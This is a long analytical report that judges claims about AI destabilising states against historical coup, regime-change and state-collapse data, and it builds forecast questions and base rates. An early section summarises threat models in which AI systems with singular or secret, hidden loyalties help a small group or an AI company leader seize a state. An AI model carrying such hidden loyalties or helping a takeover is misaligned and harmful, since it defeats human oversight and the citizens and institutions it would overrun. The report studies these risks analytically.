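# Whether AI could destabilise state institutions, judged against the record of coups, regime change and state collapse

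## What is claimed about AI, and how to state it so that it can be judged

Political scientists have recorded coups, revolutions and state failures country by country since the end of the Second World War. They can use these records to work out how often such events happen, and in what kinds of country. In the 2020s several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that it will make these events more common. Some expect AI to let a handful of people take over a country, and others expect it to leave governments unable to govern. Both claims can be judged against the historical record, but only once they are stated in a way that events could prove right or wrong. The first obstacle is vocabulary, since "regime change" and "collapse" have much narrower meanings in the datasets than in most writing about AI.

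### Governments, regimes and states

A government is the people who run a country at a given time, such as a president and her ministers. A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that determine who governs and how they reach office. A state is the organisation that taxes, polices and makes binding rules in a territory, and its tax offices, courts and police stations stay open when governments change. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, mostly through the state.

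In 1981 Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to end his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group kept ruling by the same basic rules. Egypt lost its leader but kept its regime and its state. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, contrasts this case with Tunisia, where the dictator fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest and members of the elite who had backed him helped move the country toward democracy. Tunisia's regime ended along with his rule, but the state survived.

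Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. A researcher who counted every dictator's fall as a regime change would underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half.

Deciding where one regime ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement. Geddes, in separate work, defines regimes as the formal and informal rules for selecting both leaders and policies. Svend-Erik Skaaning's *Political Regimes and Their Changes* divides the concept into four parts: the character of the rulers, access to power, the limits on rulers' power over citizens, and the limits that institutions such as courts and parliaments place on one another. A scorer can note which of the four changed. If none did, there was no regime change, even if the events were dramatic.

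### How rulers, regimes and states fall

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. The wording follows Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who maintain a widely used list of coups. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. When they added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they listed it provisionally and left the outcome to be settled within the week.

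In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office illegally extends his power. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes such events because nobody unseats the executive, so a count of coups based on their list alone will miss them. The Polity project rates countries on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity IV Country Report 2010 Series* defines a self-coup as a change of five points or more initiated by the ruling executive. Democratic backsliding, in which an elected government removes the checks on its power step by step, can produce the same result without any single step large enough to meet that threshold.

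In a mass uprising, large numbers of people outside the state try to force out its rulers. This happened in Tunisia in 2011 and Iran in 1979, though in Iran the protests brought in a new autocracy under Muslim clerics.

State collapse is the loss of central authority over most of a territory, so that no one can tax, police or make binding rules there. Johais, Bayer and Lambach, in *Conceptualising State Collapse*, assess the same three functions and find only 17 cases in the postcolonial era. Anarchy is the condition that follows until someone restores central authority. Researchers must choose how long it has to last before they call it collapse. The foreign policy scholar Charles T. Call, quoted in an encyclopedia entry at EPFL, reserves the term for countries whose state apparatus ceases to exist for several months. Polity coders use the code "interregnum" for a complete collapse of central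 political authority. The documentation for *govt_polity*, a version of their data for statistical software, gives Lebanon between 1978 and 1986 as an example. A state with corrupt police and late tax collection has low capacity, but it has not collapsed under any of these definitions.

### Two opposed claims about AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use AI to seize a state. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers who obey him, and argue that AI systems that surpass the best human experts could replace those people. Leaders might install AI systems with a singular loyalty, built to obey one person or small group openly, ahead of any law or institution. Someone inside an AI company might instead give a system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition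 to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. Or a few people might keep for themselves AI with superhuman skill at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to try, and include established democracies among the possible targets. In April 2025 they wrote that all of this would require AI far more capable than any that then existed. In their conclusion they call the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a figure.

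Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fears that governments will lose control. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the foundation, predicts that, by default, AI will cause slower governments either to fragment or to shrink to a few core tasks, while private firms take over much of the rest, including some security. His *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, also published by the foundation, makes the bolder claim that even in the best case an intelligence explosion is "likely to induce state collapse / regime change". Writers on AI use "intelligence explosion" to mean a steep acceleration of progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI.

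*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes both a "despotic Leviathan", which watches and controls its citizens too well, and an "absent Leviathan", which loses its standing to private actors with powerful AI of their own. Either would be a disaster for a constitutional government, but the first involves a gain in state capacity and the second a loss. Both could happen in different countries, or one after the other in the same country. Within one country at one time, though, evidence that AI has made the police more effective supports the fear of despotism and counts against the fear of collapse. The claim that AI destabilises states cannot be tested if a stronger state and a weaker state both count as confirmation.

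### Why Hammond's sentence cannot be scored as written

To score a forecast, a judge needs an event, a place, a deadline and a probability. Hammond gives a rough probability, "likely", but does not specify the event, place or deadline.

The biggest problem with Hammond's sentence is the slash between "state collapse" and "regime change". Regimes end fairly often and states very seldom collapse, so if either outcome counts, regime change will nearly always be the one that fulfils the prediction. Even a peaceful move from dictatorship to democracy would count, although the prediction reads like a warning of ruin. The Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook* (2018), from a research group that the US government set up to study state failure, also groups the two, listing "collapse of central authority" as a type of "adverse regime change". However, researchers who use that dataset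 can still separate them, which a reader of Hammond's sentence cannot do.

Hammond also uses "regime change" loosely. In *AI and Leviathan* he calls the displacement of licensed taxis by Uber and Lyft a "microcosmic regime change" in cities worldwide. If that counts, it is hard to think of a future in which the prediction fails.

The claim that AI could destabilise state institutions can be judged only if it specifies where and when. It could mean one country, most countries or the United States alone, and these readings have very different probabilities. Suppose that each of about 190 countries had a 1 per cent chance of regime change in any given year, independently of the others. Even without AI, the chance of at least one regime change somewhere in the world that year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85 per cent, and over ten years it would be close to certain.

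The condition is also vague. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* links the term to faster change that would confront the world with many large challenges, but a judge would still have to decide how much faster the change must be and on what date it began. The verb "induce" also adds a claim about causes, which a list of coups or collapses cannot settle.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, went through all of Hammond's theses in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* and put percentages on some of those about AI progress, such as 85 per cent that the past year had been the slowest of the next five. But on the thesis about state collapse, he agreed only that even the best cases would be "dicey". He agreed more emphatically with another thesis, that the rapid spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning would probably be enough to destabilise most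 existing US institutions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools towards a goal without a person directing each step. This thesis names a country but gives no deadline and no threshold for "destabilise", so his agreement with it is no easier to check.

### Four questions that events can answer

The table splits Hammond's sentence into four forecast questions and widens it to cover the claim about small groups. Each question covers the ten years from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036, and resolves "yes" if at least one event in the listed countries meets both the threshold and the test for AI as a cause.

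| Outcome | Threshold | Countries | AI was a cause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure by a small group | Insiders of the state, or leaders of a private company, illegally remove the executive and hold power for seven days | OECD members and China | AI systems did work for which the plotters would otherwise have needed soldiers or officials unwilling to join them |
| Executive coup | A leader in office illegally extends his power, and the country drops five or more points on the Polity scale | OECD members | AI systems carried out orders that officials had refused, or did surveillance or propaganda beyond the reach of the leader's staff |
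| Mass uprising | People outside the state force out the rulers, and the rules for choosing rulers change within a year | All countries with over one million people | AI-made messages or job losses from AI brought out crowds without which the rulers would have stayed |
| State collapse | For six months no one can tax, police or make binding rules over most of the territory | All countries with over one million people | An AI-enabled attack, or a flood of AI-made work, disabled one of those functions before central authority broke down |

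Most of the thresholds come from the datasets, so that answers can be compared with historical counts. The seven-day threshold comes from Powell and Thyne, the five-point threshold from the Polity reports, and the minimum population of one million from Geddes and colleagues. The six-month threshold is an interpretation of Call's "several months". The OECD's members, which are mostly rich democracies, serve as a fixed list of the countries where a seizure of power would be most surprising. The first question also covers China because it is the most likely rival to the United States in frontier AI.

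In one scenario that Forethought describes, the chief executive of an AI company has his robots build an army of tiny drones, strikes at key officials and announces himself as acting head of state. This does not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, although most people would call it one, because the man holds no position in the state. Their list therefore cannot supply a historical rate for it.

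A question should also name the dataset that will be used to resolve it. The Center for Systemic Peace's coup data list an attempted coup in the United States on 6 January 2021 and a successful one on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. An inauguration after an election does not seem to fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which requires an illegal attempt to unseat the executive. Two forecasters on opposite sides of a bet on "a coup in the United States" could therefore both claim to have won by citing different sources. The Center also produces the Polity scores, so whoever runs the executive coup question should have a second team apply the five-point rule independently.

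The test for whether AI caused an event will be the hardest part to apply. Plotters might have a chatbot draft their first broadcast, but they would have made the broadcast without it. Under a workable rule, a court, an official inquiry or two independent investigations must document within two years what the AI system did. A panel must then judge that without the system the event would probably have failed, or would not have begun in the period. Panels will sometimes disagree. As a partial check, a forecaster can count all the events that meet the threshold, whatever their cause, and compare the total with the number expected from past rates. An excess would not prove that AI was responsible, but the absence of one would make large effects harder to believe.

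Hammond's claim also depends on an intelligence explosion, which may not happen by 2036. Probability theory handles this with a weighted sum:

P(collapse) = P(explosion) × P(collapse if explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(collapse if no explosion)

If "likely" means 60 per cent, and we assume for illustration a 20 per cent chance of an explosion and a 1 per cent chance of collapse without one, the overall chance of collapse is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 13 per cent. Someone could therefore accept Hammond's sentence and still think collapse improbable within the decade. If no explosion comes, the sentence is untested and should not be counted as a correct or a failed forecast.

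### Base rates and the choice of comparison

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases. For political events, each case is usually a country-year, one country observed for one year. The dataset of Geddes and colleagues, for example, covers 4,587 country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2010.

Suppose a smaller record covers 50 countries over 20 years, or 1,000 country-years, and contains 20 coup attempts. The base rate is 2 per cent a year. Suppose also that 15 of the countries were rich, long-standing democracies, which had only one attempt in 300 country-years, a rate of about 0.3 per cent. The other 35 countries had 19 attempts in 700 country-years, or about 2.7 per cent. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is about 3 per cent for a country in the first group and 24 per cent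 for one in the second. Applying the overall rate to every country would give about 18 per cent, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the case at hand. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer events, so a single event can change its rate substantially. If the rich democracies in the example had seen two attempts instead of one, their rate would have doubled.

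Hammond proposes earlier technological transitions as a reference class. He lists the agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation, and says they all featured regime changes "to varying degrees". These cases can suggest ideas about AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating a rate of regime change. There are only three, and each unfolded over generations at least, long enough that almost any country will change its regime for one reason or another. To show that the technology mattered, one would need to compare the number of regime changes per country-year during the transitions with the number outside them.

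### Four tests for a mechanism

Base rates describe a world without advanced AI, so the case that AI changes the odds has to rest on a mechanism, an account of the steps by which AI would bring the outcome about. The same four questions can be put to every mechanism:

- Which known cause of the outcome, or which known barrier to it, does the mechanism act on?
- Did that cause or barrier make a difference in past cases?
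- Can AI systems move it now, as shown by experiments, capability tests or real incidents?
- What pushes the other way, including the use of AI by defenders?

In *AI and Leviathan*, for example, Hammond expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts. This would weaken state capacity, specifically the courts' ability to settle disputes. The link to collapse can be tested by checking whether states with badly backlogged courts have collapsed more often than others. Whether AI can overwhelm courts now depends on how much filings have risen and how much of the rise is due to AI. But courts can also use AI to clear cases, and Hammond expects AI judges in private arbitration to decide complicated disputes in an afternoon, which would reduce the public courts' workload but also draw authority away from them.

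A claim that AI could destabilise a state needs to show both that a factor mattered in past cases and that AI can change it. If the factor made no difference in the past, AI can change it a great deal without changing the risk. If the factor did matter but AI cannot yet change it, the claim belongs in a forecast for later years, with an explicit guess about when AI will be able to.

The second question is hard to answer for barriers that have always been present. If every coup on record needed soldiers who would follow orders, nobody can tell from the record what would happen if machines replaced them. The nearest substitute is to compare cases where the barrier was higher with cases where it was lower, such as coups that needed much of the army with coups that needed a few battalions. An estimate based on such a comparison should carry a wider margin of error than one based on a direct count.

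## Counting coups

The base rate for coups depends on which list of coups is used. Published lists differ greatly in length, mostly because they define coups differently. A standard academic list has fewer than 500 attempts since 1950, while the largest list has 1,161 events since 1945.

### What Powell and Thyne include

The definition of a coup in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* does not require the plotters to be soldiers. Their list therefore includes a 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, who failed because he could not win over enough of the military. Foreigners may help with a coup but may not lead it. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, although it probably would not have happened without the CIA. The removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian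 army carried it out.

A coup attempt must be illegal and must target the chief executive, but it need not involve any deaths. The requirement about the target rules out a revolt by Nepalese police over their food rations. In 2008 a Thai general "bluntly" advised the prime minister to step down, which does not count because giving such advice was legal.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so they score the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, as a failure. They concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their choice, but coders would then need to know what the plotters wanted. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for example, barred members of the military from running in the elections that followed. Albrecht,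 Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require ten days to allow for the uncertain period just after a takeover.

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, which gave them 1,259 alleged coups to check. They kept 450 and added seven that the earlier lists had missed, for a total of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Earlier researchers had used the word "coup" loosely. Powell and Thyne found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of the 809 cases they dropped. Another 167 involved no open attempt to take power, 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting, and 52 were self-coups.

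### Why the Cline Center's total is more than twice as large

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, aims to record every kind of coup event, including self-coups and coups by rebels and other outsiders. Version 2.2.2 of its dataset covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which are plots that never reached an attempt. It codes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup" (a self-coup).

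Without the conspiracies, 880 events remain, still far more than Powell and Thyne count. Restricting the actors and the years removes most of the difference. Albrecht and colleagues took an earlier version of the Cline data, kept only military coups between 1946 and 2005, and counted 511 events, of which 227 succeeded.

The Cline total also grows as its compilers search harder. The version that ran to the end of 2023 had 1,000 events by the Cline Center's count. Two updates since then added 161, but 66 of these came from re-examining cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and 47 from checking another dataset. At most 48 came from the regular annual reviews of potential new events, so the increase does not mean that 161 coup events took place in about two years.

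| Dataset | Years | Events | Successes | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | Open attempts by state insiders; seven days in power |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | As above |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | Open attempts by military officers; ten days in power |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | Forceful seizures by ruling or political elites |
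| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | Attempts by any actor, self-coups and conspiracies |

Coup lists with similar totals can disagree about individual cases. Albrecht and colleagues' count for 1950–2017 is within two events of Powell and Thyne's, but it leaves out 34 coups that Powell and Thyne include and adds 37 others. The choice of list would hardly change the global coup rate, but it could change the rate for a single country.

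Coups by soldiers make up most of each of these lists. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, find that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians only a few. There are therefore few past cases against which to judge the fear that a few civilians with AI could seize a state.

### Coups that leave the regime in place

In *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced Colpus, a dataset that separates coups that only reshuffle the leadership from coups that end the regime. They found that poverty predicts only the coups that end regimes.

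According to the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), coders use Geddes and colleagues' data on autocracies to decide whether a successful coup ended the regime or only replaced its leader, which they call a reshuffle. Habib Bourguiba's removal in Tunisia in 1987 counts as a reshuffle because the regime survived. The 1974 coup in Portugal removed Marcelo Caetano and ended his regime. Of the 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, 40 were reshuffles and 38 ended the regime. The share that ended the regime, just under half, is close to the share Geddes and colleagues found for all leadership changes.

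Failed attempts are harder to classify because the coders must guess what the plotters would have done with power. They look at whether the plotters were junior officers, relatives of the leader or members of his ethnic group. An attempt by junior officers against a civilian leader, for instance, counts as an attempt to end the regime. The coders acknowledge that some of these judgements are subjective and describe each case so that others can disagree.

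### From a count to a yearly rate

Powell and Thyne still update their list, though they have announced substantial revisions, so any rate drawn from it is provisional. A count of their list to the end of 2023 gives 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded, in a little over 12,000 country-years. The yearly rates are:

Attempts: 491 ÷ 12,000 = 0.041, or about 4 per cent

Successes: 245 ÷ 12,000 = 0.020, or about 2 per cent

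To turn a yearly rate *p* into the chance of at least one event in ten years, a forecaster works out the chance that nothing happens in any of the ten years and subtracts it from one:

P(at least one in ten years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

The chance of at least one coup attempt in a decade is 1 − 0.959¹⁰, or about 34 per cent, and the chance of at least one successful coup is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Multiplying the yearly rates by ten would give 41 and 20 per cent, which is too high because it counts a decade with two coups twice.

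The 4 per cent figure slightly overstates the share of country-years with an attempt, because some countries had several attempts in one year. The codebook that Powell and Thyne (2011) published with the data allows for up to four attempts per country in a year, and no country had exceeded four by then. If one in ten attempts followed another in the same country and year, the share of country-years with any attempt would be 3.7 per cent rather than 4.1.

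The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next, but neither assumption fits the history of coups.

### How the answer changes with the period

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s. There were 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, or about one for every ten countries in each of those years, since there were roughly 120 independent countries at the time. Attempts then became less common, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

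Subtracting the 1950–2010 total from the 1950–2023 total gives a rough figure for 2011–2023. The country-years below are approximate, with about 190 countries assumed after 2010.

| Period | Country-years | Attempts | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years | Successes | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2023 | 12,000 | 491 | 4.1% | 34% | 245 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 1950–2010 | 9,500 | 457 | 4.8% | 39% | 227 | 2.4% | 22% |
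| 2011–2023 | 2,500 | 34 | 1.4% | 13% | 18 | 0.7% | 7% |

The choice of period changes the ten-year chance of an attempt by a factor of three. The recent rate seems the better basis for a forecast starting in 2027, because the Cold War and the first years of independence in Africa and Asia are over. But that rate rests on only 34 attempts, and some of the difference between the two totals may reflect corrections to earlier years rather than new coups.

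Coup attempts hardly became more frequent over the past decade, even though commentators began to write of an epidemic of coups. The updated list had 475 attempts and 235 successes by the end of 2017. The same subtraction gives 18 attempts and eight successes for 2011–2017, and 16 attempts and ten successes for 2018–2023. Attempts went from 2.6 a year to 2.7, and successes rose from about 1.1 a year to 1.7. With numbers this small, the rise in successes could easily be chance.

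### How it changes with the region

Powell and Thyne count 169 coup attempts in Africa between 1950 and 2010, 145 in the Americas, 72 in the Middle East, 59 in Asia and 12 in Europe. Africa had roughly 2,400 country-years of independence in that period and Europe roughly 2,100, so the yearly rate of attempts per country was about 7 per cent in Africa and 0.6 per cent in Europe. At those rates, an average African country had about a 52 per cent chance of at least one attempt over ten years, and an average European country about 6 per cent.

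Countries within a region also differ. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, more than any other country, while Mexico had none during its long authoritarian period, which lasted until 2000. Venezuela had 13 attempts by the end of 2023, and none succeeded.

### How clustering changes it

A country that has four coup attempts in a century has an average risk of 4 per cent a year. If the attempts come at random, about a third of its decades will include at least one. If all four come in a single year of crisis, only one decade in ten will, though the average is the same. When coups cluster, a formula that assumes random timing overstates the risk for a country in a quiet period and understates it for one that has just had a coup.

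Bolivia averaged about two coup attempts every three years until 1984, then had none from 1985 to 2023. A forecaster relying on that record in 1984 would have called a coup in the next decade almost certain. The average for the whole 74 years, about 31 per cent a year, is too low for the earlier period and too high for the later one.

The number of countries that have never had a coup attempt also shows how uneven the risk is. If every country faced the average risk of 4.8 per cent a year, one independent for fifty years would have only about a 9 per cent chance of avoiding an attempt. But Powell and Thyne found attempts in only 94 states between 1950 and 2010, so about half the world's countries had none. The average describes few countries well because it combines some that have run a much higher risk, at least for a time, with many that have run hardly any.

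### Africa since 2020

An Agence France-Presse list that Modern Ghana published in December 2025 has ten successful coups in Africa in a little over five years:

| Year | Successful coups |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali (August) |
| 2021 | Mali (May), Guinea (September), Sudan (October) |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) |
| 2023 | Niger (July), Gabon (August) |
| 2025 | Madagascar (October), Guinea-Bissau (November) |

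Africa's 54 countries had ten successful coups in the six years from 2020 to 2025, a rate of about 3.1 per cent per country per year, or 27 per cent over ten years. About half of the continent's 169 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, a rate of roughly 3.6 per cent a year. The recent wave has therefore brought Africa back to about its long-run average after a quieter spell. Even so, the recent rate is inflated by starting the count in the year the wave began. The ten coups took place in only eight countries, and five of the coups were in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, neighbours in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

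The two most recent attempts failed. In December 2025 a group of soldiers in Benin announced that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, but the army regained control. On 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niger took some of their colleagues hostage at an air base in the capital, Niamey, and fired shots near the presidential palace. Asadu reports in *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* that the presidential guard subdued them with the help of Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force. Analysts told him that either side could have won until the Russians stepped in.

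Asadu calls the events in Niger a mutiny. A mutiny, in which soldiers defy their officers, counts as a coup attempt only if they also try to unseat the executive. In *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, Ehigiator (2026) quotes a security source who said the soldiers had tried to enter the palace and the guard had pushed them back. If the source is right, the event belongs on the list of coup attempts, where Powell and Thyne have provisionally put it.

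In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, suggests why coups cluster in the Sahel. Officers seized power there by promising to defeat jihadist insurgents. When the insurgency got worse, junior officers and frontline soldiers bore the losses but had little say in how the junta fought the war, and some turned against it. On this account, one coup creates the conditions for the next, which would also explain why Niger's earlier record predicts its risk better than the African average does.

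Guinea-Bissau's coup is harder to classify. The military took power three days after a general election, before officials had announced the results. The ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, announced the coup himself, and the opposition suspected him of staging it to escape defeat, according to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026). He has always denied it. If he did stage it, it began as something closer to an executive coup. But the junta has since removed his allies from the army and government and postponed elections until November 2028, as the Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports.

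### Mistaking a world rate for a country rate

At the 2011–2023 rate, the chance of at least one coup attempt in a given year is about 93 per cent for the world and 1.4 per cent for an average country. Readers get news of coups from all over the world, which makes a coup in any one country seem more likely than it is.

The opposite mistake is to apply the average for all countries to a group that is unlike the rest. The question about seizure by a small group, for example, covers the 38 members of the OECD and China. If each of these 39 countries had the world's long-run rate of successful coups, 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one among them in ten years would be 1 − 0.98³⁹⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. Even the lower rate of 0.7 per cent would give about 94 per cent. Rich democracies have had far fewer coups than these rates imply. A forecaster who began with the world rate would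 therefore expect a coup in the OECD by 2036 even if AI made no difference, and a coup there would seem to confirm the forecast even though it had little to do with AI.

### Leaving out the plots that nobody saw

About half the attempts on Powell and Thyne's list succeeded, but the list can't show what share of all plots succeed. Most plotters presumably wait until they think they have a good chance, and the list leaves out those who give up or whose partners betray them. The Cline data include some of these plotters. Realised coups make up 54 per cent of the attempts in that dataset, but only 41 per cent of the events when its 281 known conspiracies are also counted. Nobody knows how many conspiracies stayed hidden, but if there were three for each known one, the share would drop to about 24 per cent.

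When plots become public, they may do so late and on the government's word alone. Equatorial Guinea's authorities say they foiled a coup with help from Russian intelligence, which had warned them about a container of weapons bound for the port of Bata. The operation began in late June 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, according to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement annonce avoir déjoué un coup d'État grâce à l'aide russe* (2026). In Mali, the authorities arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after a reported coup attempt in August 2025. Burkina Faso's government said it had uncovered a plot in January 2026 and named Paul-Henri Damiba, whom the country's current ruler overthrew in 2022, as one of the organisers. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* describes both cases as part of the juntas' efforts to protect themselves through purges.

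Governments also have reasons to invent plots, since a foiled coup can justify emergency rule or the arrest of rivals. A list that includes plots will therefore count some that never existed. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours partly for this reason, although doing so omits many real plots. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks an attempt as possibly staged if the leader supplies the only evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of arranging it.

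Coup counts can also miss attempts that the press did not report. The *New York Times* supplies 77 per cent of the sources that Powell and Thyne cite, and an attempt that ended within hours in a country with few foreign reporters could easily go unnoticed. To test for this, they checked whether the alleged coups they could not verify were concentrated in particular regions. The unverified share was somewhat higher where Western media coverage was thin, but the difference was not statistically significant.

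Hidden plots matter for judging AI because AI could change how many of them turn into attempts. Better surveillance might help a government arrest plotters before they act, so the count of attempts would fall even if just as many people wanted to seize power. If AI systems did work that now requires dozens of accomplices, fewer people could betray the plot, and more plots might get far enough for researchers to count them.

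## Counting the ends of regimes and the collapse of states

About half of the successful coups in autocracies left the regime in place, and many regimes end without a coup. Coups, regime changes and the much rarer state collapses therefore need to be counted separately.

### How often autocratic regimes end

Geddes and colleagues identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Since 54 dictatorships were still in power in 2010, about 226 regimes ended during the 4,587 country-years of autocracy in their data:

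226 ÷ 4,587 = 0.049, or about 5 per cent a year

At that rate an autocracy has about a 40 per cent chance of losing its regime within ten years. Half of all autocratic regimes would fall within 14 years, which matches the median duration Geddes and colleagues report. A constant yearly risk therefore describes autocracies as a group fairly well.

It fits particular kinds of autocracy badly. Military regimes, in which officers govern together and can restrain the leader, ended at about 13 per cent a year. Monarchies ended at about 2 per cent a year, though only 12 fell in the whole period. Over ten years these rates give a 75 per cent chance of breakdown for a military regime and 18 per cent for a monarchy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, add that military-led regimes last longer when one man concentrates power in his own hands.

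*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) sets a lower threshold for regime change and goes back to 1789. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, it counts 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. In Iran, for example, Geddes and colleagues count a single regime from 1925 until the shah fled in 1979, while Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of 1953.

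Djuve and colleagues also count a regime change when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults. Under that rule, Switzerland would have changed regime in 1971, when women gained the federal vote. Their list is valuable for studying long-run patterns, but a forecast based on its rate of regime change would count some events that were not destabilising.

### The routes by which regimes end

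In Djuve and colleagues' data, coups ended the most regimes, if coups by soldiers and by other insiders are counted together. Rulers ended almost as many by changing the rules themselves, for instance by turning a monarchy into a republic or handing a colony over to self-rule. Liberalisation guided by the rulers, wars between states and foreign intervention each ended more regimes than mass uprisings did, and uprisings ended more than self-coups or civil wars.

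These categories overlap. In Egypt in 2011, for example, crowds filled the capital for weeks until the army removed the president. Djuve and colleagues record every process that contributed to a regime's end, then choose the one they judge most important. A different choice can reclassify the same case from an uprising to a coup.

Elections also end autocracies, but Geddes and colleagues count a defeat at the polls only if the rulers let the winner take office, as Mexico's long-ruling party did in 2000. They class elections and rule changes by insiders as unforced endings, and coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions as forced ones. Nearly three-quarters of unforced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five forced endings. If about 45 per cent of all endings led to democracy, these proportions imply that force ended roughly half of the regimes.

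Force was most common against personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, and played a part in more than 80 per cent of their falls. Such rulers have good reason to cling to power, since 69 per cent faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Even so, most regime breakdowns of all kinds involved no deaths.

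Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, argue that autocrats have become more likely to lose power through popular revolt and less likely to lose it through coups. They attribute part of the decline in coups to the end of the Cold War, when Western powers changed their aims and many military regimes disappeared. Military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 per cent by the time the article was written. But Djuve and colleagues, using a much longer record, find that revolt has risen and fallen before. Uprisings ended regimes most often around 1848 and in the 1920s, and by 2016 they were doing so almost as often.

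### How often mass uprisings succeed

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has compiled a list of mass campaigns since 1900 that tried to remove a government or win independence for a territory. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that about half of the nonviolent campaigns and about a quarter of the violent ones succeeded. After 2010 the success rates fell to about a third for nonviolent campaigns and less than a tenth for violent ones. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have been smaller, relied too much on street demonstrations, and faced governments that learned how to divide them.

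These are success rates per campaign, so they do not give the yearly risk that a government will fall to an uprising. That risk also depends on how often campaigns begin:

Yearly risk = chance that a campaign begins × chance that it succeeds

If campaigns begin in 2 per cent of country-years and half succeed, the yearly risk that a government falls this way is 1 per cent. If twice as many campaigns begin but only a third succeed, the risk rises to about 1.3 per cent. More governments can therefore fall even when a smaller share of campaigns succeeds. Anyone predicting how AI will affect revolts needs to specify whether it will change how often campaigns begin, how often they succeed, or both. A tool that helps people start protests and also helps the police break them up could leave the yearly risk about the same.

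Mark Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) describes how revolutions since 1900 have moved from the countryside to the cities. This matters for the survival of states because a rural insurgency takes over one district at a time and drives out its officials, whereas a crowd in the capital can bring down a president while tax offices in the provinces stay open.

### Democracies and backsliding

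*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The report comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of country experts to score political institutions. It finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

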